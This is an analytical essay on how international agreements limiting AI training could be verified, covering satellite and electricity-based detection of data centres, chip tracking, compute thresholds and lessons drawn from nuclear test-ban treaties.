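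Researchers usually measure the size of a data centre in H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so these data centres need cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, in which a program that classified the images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

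Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, or as much as about 20 American households. Around 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average, so the amount alone is not enough to identify a training site. But AI training runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six used electricity almost as steadily as a training site would.

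Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers stole power at sites that used an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its grid with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because a load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary among millions of commercial customers. Parshall answers that the steadiness of the load rules out many of those customers. That is convincing for a site that nobody has tried to hide, but for other sites, electricity data can only suggest where to look. In many of Parshall's scenarios, monitoring the whole United States would take about 30,000 physical inspections a year, roughly as many as the federal workplace safety agency carries out. Foreign inspectors would also need the host government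 to hand over the electricity records, whereas satellite monitoring doesn't require anyone's consent.

### Counting chips

Tracing chips to their owners is easier than locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but found which data centres house the chips for only 15 percent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

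New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip and track it to a declared data centre. Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests has no equivalent, since it detects a bomb only when it explodes.

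*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread one training run over several sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras at known sites as soon as governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would make this less intrusive, but they need better protection against tampering, which Scher and colleagues think would take two to five years to develop.

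### Measuring a training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, separate checking declared work from making sure that no undeclared work is going on. For a known data centre, the two tasks come together in a kind of bookkeeping:

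1. The operator declares what its chips did and for how long.
2. Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared calculations on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.
3. Sensors measure power use or network traffic to check that the declared work accounts for all the activity.
4. If too few hours of chip time remain unexplained to complete a banned training run, the data centre has complied.

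No one has yet shown that this works against a government determined to cheat. Several 2026 studies test or design parts of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a group of chips, as raw evidence for inspectors. It does not address undeclared computers.

Other researchers are trying to recognise training from electrical measurements. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, so the power it draws has a regular rhythm that inference usually lacks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for signs of training in five-second recordings of the current supplied to one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for them in the simulated power use of a whole data centre. Both are early steps towards monitoring a real data centre with thousands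 of chips.

A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send and receive very little. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that the groups can still run models but can't train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit the site.

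The verification methods closest to ready rely on people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these three until engineers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how likely an employee is to report a secret project.

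### Purpose, abilities and use

Training compute does not show what a training run was for. A medical model and a general-purpose one might use the same number of operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors read the code for each monitored run and check it for forbidden new methods. They could also examine the training data, for example to see whether another AI model had written it. Little of this needs new technology, but developers would have to show foreign inspectors some of their most valuable secrets. The inspections would also miss research that people do on paper or on a few chips.

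Testing a finished model can show what it can do. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors need to know that they have the right model, that testing will not leak either side's secrets, and that the tests measure what matters. Chips with secure areas that run only code approved by both sides could help confirm the model's identity and protect secrets, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Better chips would not make the tests more informative. Testing is much easier when the developer cooperates. In October 2026 the American company Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

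How models are used is the hardest thing to check because inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. Many companies already screen requests for signs of an attempt to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete this screening is. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run a copy that the developer cannot see. A developer with unpublished weights could keep them inside a few secure data centres and let inspectors monitor those centres.

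### One draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Their draft would be led by the United States and China. It draws these lines:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
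- It bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.
- It requires governments to place any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site.

Many models had already exceeded the limit of 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10^24, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expected models below it to be safe with the methods of the time and wanted a margin for better methods. The 16-chip cap was chosen more for practical reasons. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and smaller groups of chips would be increasingly hard to detect.

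Other proposals draw the line elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four, with bans that begin at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. All four could rely on much the same detection technology, so the thousandfold range must come mainly from different judgements about which models are dangerous and how much intrusion governments would accept.

### How low a limit could inspectors enforce?

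The 16-chip cap is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on an unmonitored site. The time a run takes is:

time = C / (N × r × u)

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. For 16 chips at 10^15 operations a second and 50 percent use, the total speed is 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes a hundredth of that, about two weeks.

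Scher and colleagues give times half as long, two years and about a week, because they assume the chips use less precise numbers, which chips can process twice as fast. On either assumption, the 16-chip cap protects well against a banned training run but poorly against an unreported one. The draft lets the reporting rule depend partly on honesty because it treats models trained with 10^22 FLOP as harmless for now.

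A four-year run would probably not be worth starting, because someone who began later with better chips and methods could overtake it. Parshall estimates the longest worthwhile run with this formula:

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. Parshall assumes these rates would be 6, 50 and 3 percent under an agreement like this one. As continuous rates, they add up to about 0.49, which gives a limit of about two years. In that time, 16 chips at the slower speed would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the banned amount.

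The same arithmetic shows what happens if inspectors can find only larger sites:

| Chips at an undetected site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Training compute in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

Satellites reliably find only sites of about 10,000 chips or more, so governments that relied on them alone could not enforce a limit much below 10^26 FLOP on a year-long run. A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to police. Parshall calculates that reaching it within two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, well within what satellites can find.

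Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on chip records, electricity data, and help from each country's own authorities. These methods need not find every site with 17 chips. A site with 100 chips would take more than seven months to reach the limit, which gives inspectors time to find it, but one with 1,000 would take about three weeks. The draft's ban therefore depends mostly on finding sites with 100 to 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily inspectors could find a site with 1,000, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They treat chips that work together over a network as a single group, because many small sites could otherwise add up to a large one.

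The lowest enforceable limit therefore falls as governments grant more access, rather than being fixed by a single physical threshold. Similarly, the sensitivity of the 1958 seismic network depended on how many posts the Soviet Union would host.

### Why the limit loses its meaning

A fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Parshall still used that rate in November 2026. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

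If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, one that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. By then, 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips and eventually monitor ordinary computers. If an agreement slowed improvements in training methods to 50 percent a year, the rate Parshall assumes, the same drop would take about 11 years.

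Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap will not pause AI development, even if it is lower than what developers commonly use, because better methods and data will continue to improve the models. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research into training methods. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical. But the ban would shift much of the verification from counting chips to finding out what people are working on, which is far harder.

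Computation during inference also weakens the limit. OpenAI's o-series models, which appeared in 2024, showed that a model can solve harder problems if it performs more operations while working on them. A limit on training compute does not count these operations. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s running a permitted model in a monitored data centre could perform 10^24 operations every 2.3 days without breaking the rule. Training compute would then gradually become a less reliable measure of what the model could achieve. Scher and Thiergart foresaw in 2024 that governments might have to regulate inference as well.

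This matters most when models help build their successors. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That help comes from running models, so a cap on training compute would not prevent it.

### A rule about what a model is used for

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule aimed directly at this feedback. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development more generally. Amodei opposes a halt, but the proposed speed limit would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

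Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company will not use a new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during that time. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Compute records could not show whether a company had kept this promise. At best, they might show how many chips the new model was running on and for how long. A model may use the same chips in the same way whether it is writing code for a customer or code to train its successor. An inspector would have to read what employees and automated programs asked the model to do, then decide whether the work was meant to improve future models and whether the model was strong enough for the rule to apply. Evaluators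 inside the company, with access like an employee's, could do much of this, but foreign governments and competitors would have to trust them.

Anthropic also promised to postpone the main training run for its next model from November to January. This promise would be easier to check, because a run that large would show up in a data centre's power use and network traffic. A ban on running the new model at all during the waiting period would also be easier to verify than a ban on one kind of use, but it would prevent safety testing.

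The waiting period may also have only a modest effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on a forecast that nobody can yet test of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Even so, the waiting period addresses a source of progress that a limit on training compute does not.

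## 2023 to 2026: should an AI agreement ban only what can be verified?

Governments could limit an AI agreement to activities that inspectors can already check, or they could ban more and accept that some cheating would go unnoticed. Test ban negotiators faced the same choice, and writers on AI agreements cite the test bans in support of both options. The treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 each suggest a different policy. Seismologists designed a monitoring network before the 1996 treaty, which suggests a fourth policy of building the monitoring before negotiating the rules.

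### Starting with what inspectors can check

In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests where they thought they could monitor them and left the hardest case for later. The best argument for starting an AI agreement this way is that verification systems tend to grow stronger. Mauricio Baker made this argument in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study done mainly as a contractor for the AI company OpenAI. The study compared the checks on three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure and had replaced a weaker one.

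The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear material to make bombs. At first it inspected only research reactors, but during the 1960s its inspections expanded to all the nuclear facilities a country declared. In the 1990s many countries also let it look for undeclared ones. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but each country had to ratify wider inspections, which took years longer. Baker recommends starting with a similarly incomplete verification system for AI, provided its founders give it the power to expand.

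The strongest verification systems faced few known attempts at serious cheating, but Baker acknowledges that any cheating that stayed secret would not appear in their record. Their record is therefore better evidence that governments will accept intrusive checks than that the checks catch every cheater.

A rule that covered only what can be checked today would hardly restrict AI development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint AI project. They do not think governments could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but they expect that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors who can enter a data centre can often do without verification technology that is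 not yet available.

The main objection to a partial ban is that development may continue in whatever the ban leaves out. After 1963 the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades. Under a cap on large training runs, developers could work instead on better training methods and on running finished models for longer. The 1963 treaty still reduced fallout. None of these writers asks whether a partial AI ban would have a similar benefit of its own, but the comparison suggests that it would need one, because a training cap that only moved the same work elsewhere would be worth much less than the 1963 treaty.

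### A threshold that can move

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for their cap on training compute, arguing that a number leaves less room for dispute than a qualitative rule. The precedent is poor evidence for this, because the two governments agreed on the number and then argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests exceeded it. Counting operations inside a monitored data centre should be easier than estimating a yield from thousands of kilometres away. Chips can work with more or less precise numbers, so the draft prevents an obvious dispute by counting operations in two ways and applying the higher total.

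The draft also lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto, so either could block a lower limit.

The 150-kiloton limit set in 1974 was never lowered, although American officials had thought from the start that they could verify a much lower one. Better detection did not reduce it because the limit had not been based on what could be detected. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, counts the treaty among the forerunners of the CTBT, so a limit of zero arguably did replace the 150-kiloton limit, but only 22 years later, after the Cold War had ended.

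Unlike a limit on yield, a fixed limit on training compute would also weaken over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a 21-month delay before the limit took effect, like the one after the 1974 signing, would weaken it as much as raising it nearly sevenfold.

Finke expects that governments will also want to raise the limit once research has made AI development safer. Finke looked for a model in treaties on weapons and the environment, but none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends keeping the limit in place for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. So an AI agreement might need to lower its limit as training methods improve and raise it as safety research succeeds, and governments could easily disagree about which change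 was due.

### Banning the whole category

The 1996 treaty bans even explosions too small for any network to record, and some people want an equally broad rule for AI. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues' own draft agreement would bar governments from allowing any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, including research that may leave few traces.

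Supporters of a broad rule can answer that governments have never required perfect verification. In 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, defended a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said in testimony that Harack and colleagues quote. A broad rule is also easier to apply to evidence from a defector or whistleblower, because investigators who have proof of the forbidden work do not also have to show that it exceeded a size limit.

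The objection is that one hidden AI project might matter far more than one small nuclear test. Scher and colleagues write that the secret creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and compare the danger to a large nuclear war. Test ban negotiators could tolerate imperfect detection because a single secret test mattered little and each further test added to the risk of being caught. That risk would not build up for a government that needed only one hidden training run.

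The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a ban much wider than its checks. It forbade most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but until the 1990s IAEA inspectors mainly checked declared facilities. Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting, and the agency learned of this only after the 1991 war. Governments then gave inspectors much wider powers, but with superintelligence they might not have time to learn from a near miss.

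Two points weaken the objection, though both are inferences from the figures, not arguments that these writers make. A training run lasts for weeks or months and needs a site full of chips throughout, whereas a nuclear explosion is over in an instant. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden site each week, their chance of finding it would be 94 percent within six months but only 27 percent within three weeks. This assumes that each week's chance is independent of the others, but a method of concealment that works in the first week may well keep working.

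A model can also exceed the draft's training cap without being superintelligent. Many models had already done so by the time the draft appeared, without causing the disaster it is meant to prevent. If the cap were set far below the dangerous level, a missed breach would be tolerable, much as a test of a few kilograms was tolerable in 1996. But the gap between the cap and the dangerous level shrinks as training methods improve.

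### Building the monitoring first

The Group of Scientific Experts began designing a seismic network in 1976, twenty years before there was a treaty to monitor. According to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019), Ola Dahlman, one of the group's chairmen, concluded that scientists can do such preparation before political negotiations start, or even without them. The group also helped keep the idea of a total ban alive when governments had little interest in one.

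Several proposals for AI follow this approach. *Verification of Frontier AI Models*, a brief by a UN scientific advisory board, recommends developing a trusted verification system and describes monitoring computing power as one of the most promising methods. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international bodies with their own inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other.

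Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a worldwide network that would combine data on electricity, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use. An anomaly would automatically give inspectors the right to visit. Under the CTBT, by contrast, a government must accuse another and then win 30 votes. They think AI inspections should not depend on an accusation, because governments hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. An automatic rule would avoid that problem but would need a low rate of false alarms, and nobody yet knows how often the proposed network would raise them.

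AI might change beyond recognition during twenty years of preparation, and even the five years that Harack and colleagues assume could be too long. A working verification system also does not guarantee a treaty. By the late 1960s seismologists had the detection capability that the United States had wanted in 1963, but testing continued for more than twenty years.

Preparation can also become an excuse for delay, as the Reagan administration's insistence on CORRTEX did in the 1980s. Governments that want to postpone an AI agreement could keep asking for one more trial. That is a reason to fix the purpose and date of each trial in advance, but not to put off preparation until a treaty exists, because a government that wanted an agreement during a crisis would then have no means of verifying it.

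### How fear of spying and demands for certainty reinforce each other

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts the assumption behind all of these policies, that better monitoring makes agreement easier. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) starts with the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections and points out that neither number came from seismology. He then considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise.

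Even this agreement would expose secrets. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a company organises its most valuable process. Daley places data centres between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one use, and biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them is hard to classify.

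He describes a loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits what monitors can see.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI could speed this up. Software that searches monitoring records for signs of a forbidden run can also find other things, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Monitors can store the records and analyse them years later with better software. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the most that anyone might ever learn from it. Daley argues that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder for this reason.

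In the test ban negotiations, better monitoring sometimes reduced the need for inspections. When American seismologists found in 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than they had thought, the United States asked for fewer inspections. Distant seismometers later identified many events that would once have required a visit. But a seismometer in Norway could detect little in the Soviet Union besides earthquakes and explosions. Detailed records from inside a data centre would reveal much more, so the loop is a greater danger for AI. This is still a prediction, since no such AI agreement exists.

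Daley mainly recommends what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should be able to show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else. Technical experts would list what each method could reveal, including through repeated queries or when combined with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the records and let the monitored country check what monitors had collected. Researchers have reduced unneeded disclosures in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government.

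Nuclear inspectors have used a simple version of this idea. Baker describes how, under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. Counting chips in a sealed rack could work the same way. Checking what the chips had computed would be much harder, because the evidence is part of what must be kept secret.

He also wants independent teams to test claims that cheating would be easy. In the dispute over muffled nuclear tests, opponents of a ban assumed ideal caverns, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig them. For AI, both sides would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test, disclose who was paying, and repeat each other's experiments. A trusted panel could publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty, but not instructions for evasion.

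Daley proposes starting joint trials now, in short cycles that the participants could revise. Monitoring would have to work during a training run, because once a model exists, someone may already have copied it. Governments would also agree in advance on a quick way to challenge each other and on penalties that increase with the seriousness of a breach. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not to end it. That seems right, since a panel can estimate the risk of cheating but can't decide how much risk a government should accept.

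### Comparing nuclear tests with AI training

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology that changes quickly, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the two technologies need not be alike for the comparison to be useful, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and use the history to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not help governments choose between a partial ban, a threshold and a total ban, since nuclear history has precedents for all three. That choice depends on the differences in the table.

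| | Nuclear tests | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal outside the country | seismic waves, which a tester can weaken but not stop | heat, visible from space, which shows a large data centre but not its work |
| Civilian use | very little | very common |
| Speed of change | slow | fast |
| Harm from one violation | usually small | disputed, possibly enormous |
| Who does the work | government laboratories | mostly private companies |
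| Value of a lead | limited once both sides had large arsenals | disputed, possibly decisive |

The lack of a signal matters most for verification. Harack and colleagues conclude that no state can reliably learn from outside what another's computers are doing, so an AI agreement would need cooperation from the start, whereas the United States monitored the 1963 treaty without any Soviet help. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear inspectors can settle many questions with a physical measurement. Inspectors once measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument shows whether an AI model will be dangerous.

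AI monitors do have one advantage, because few companies can make the specialised chips that training requires. Baker notes that uranium sources and processing plants are much more widespread. But Hatz's review also covers work on the limits of comparing chips with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a developer can release a trained model for others to copy, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

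Civilian uses complicated even the test bans, which ended up setting the same limits for peaceful explosions as for weapon tests. A compute cap likewise applies whatever a model is for. But governments gave up only a few canals and gas projects, while a low cap would stop much useful work. Scher and colleagues would therefore let their technical body exempt safe uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap. Each exemption would require inspectors to judge what a run was for, which a numerical cap is meant to avoid.

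Because AI changes fast, monitors would also have to reach conclusions quickly. Baker found that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted its stronger inspections. That pace may be acceptable when a weapons programme takes many years. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

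The IAEA already inspects private nuclear companies, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. Hiring inspectors may be a bigger one. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The value of a lead affects whether governments would want an agreement. Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader did expect that, it would have little reason to warn its rival. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would give it up. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's weapons. The leading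 AI powers may likewise need to believe that the race endangers them both.

The United States had a lead in 1963 as well, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty partly because continued underground testing would protect it. An AI agreement meant to stop a race could not protect a lead in this way.

### Which lessons still apply

Daley's view that adequate verification is a political judgement still applies despite all these differences, because it does not depend on the technology. Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system also applies, but only if the system can expand faster than the IAEA did. Nuclear methods are useful too, and Baker and colleagues used a list of verification tasks from the IAEA as the starting point for their own list for AI.

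These conclusions are inferences from the test ban record, and none of these writers argues them in this form. An AI agreement can ban more than inspectors can detect, but how much more should depend on the harm a missed violation would do. Governments could ban small training runs or research that they can only partly monitor, as long as a single breach would do little damage. If a run might produce a model nobody could control, governments would need to detect the preparations, because a ban backed only by the hope of finding out later would be reckless.

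A fixed compute limit becomes looser as training methods improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to veto changes. The agreement could lower the limit on a schedule unless both governments voted to keep it. Some governments might refuse to sign on those terms, or withdraw later, but the disagreement would then be explicit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union dropped a clause on reviewing their nuclear test limit, so any reduction depended on future goodwill.

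The organisations that lose most from a ban will probably demand something in return. In 1963 the American weapons laboratories kept the right to test underground, which let weapons development continue. In 1995 Clinton promised them money to maintain existing weapons without testing, which was compatible with a total ban. AI companies might similarly accept paid work on safety or on approved uses of existing models instead of larger training runs. But they expect far greater profits from new models than the laboratories ever earned from tests, so compensating them would cost much more.
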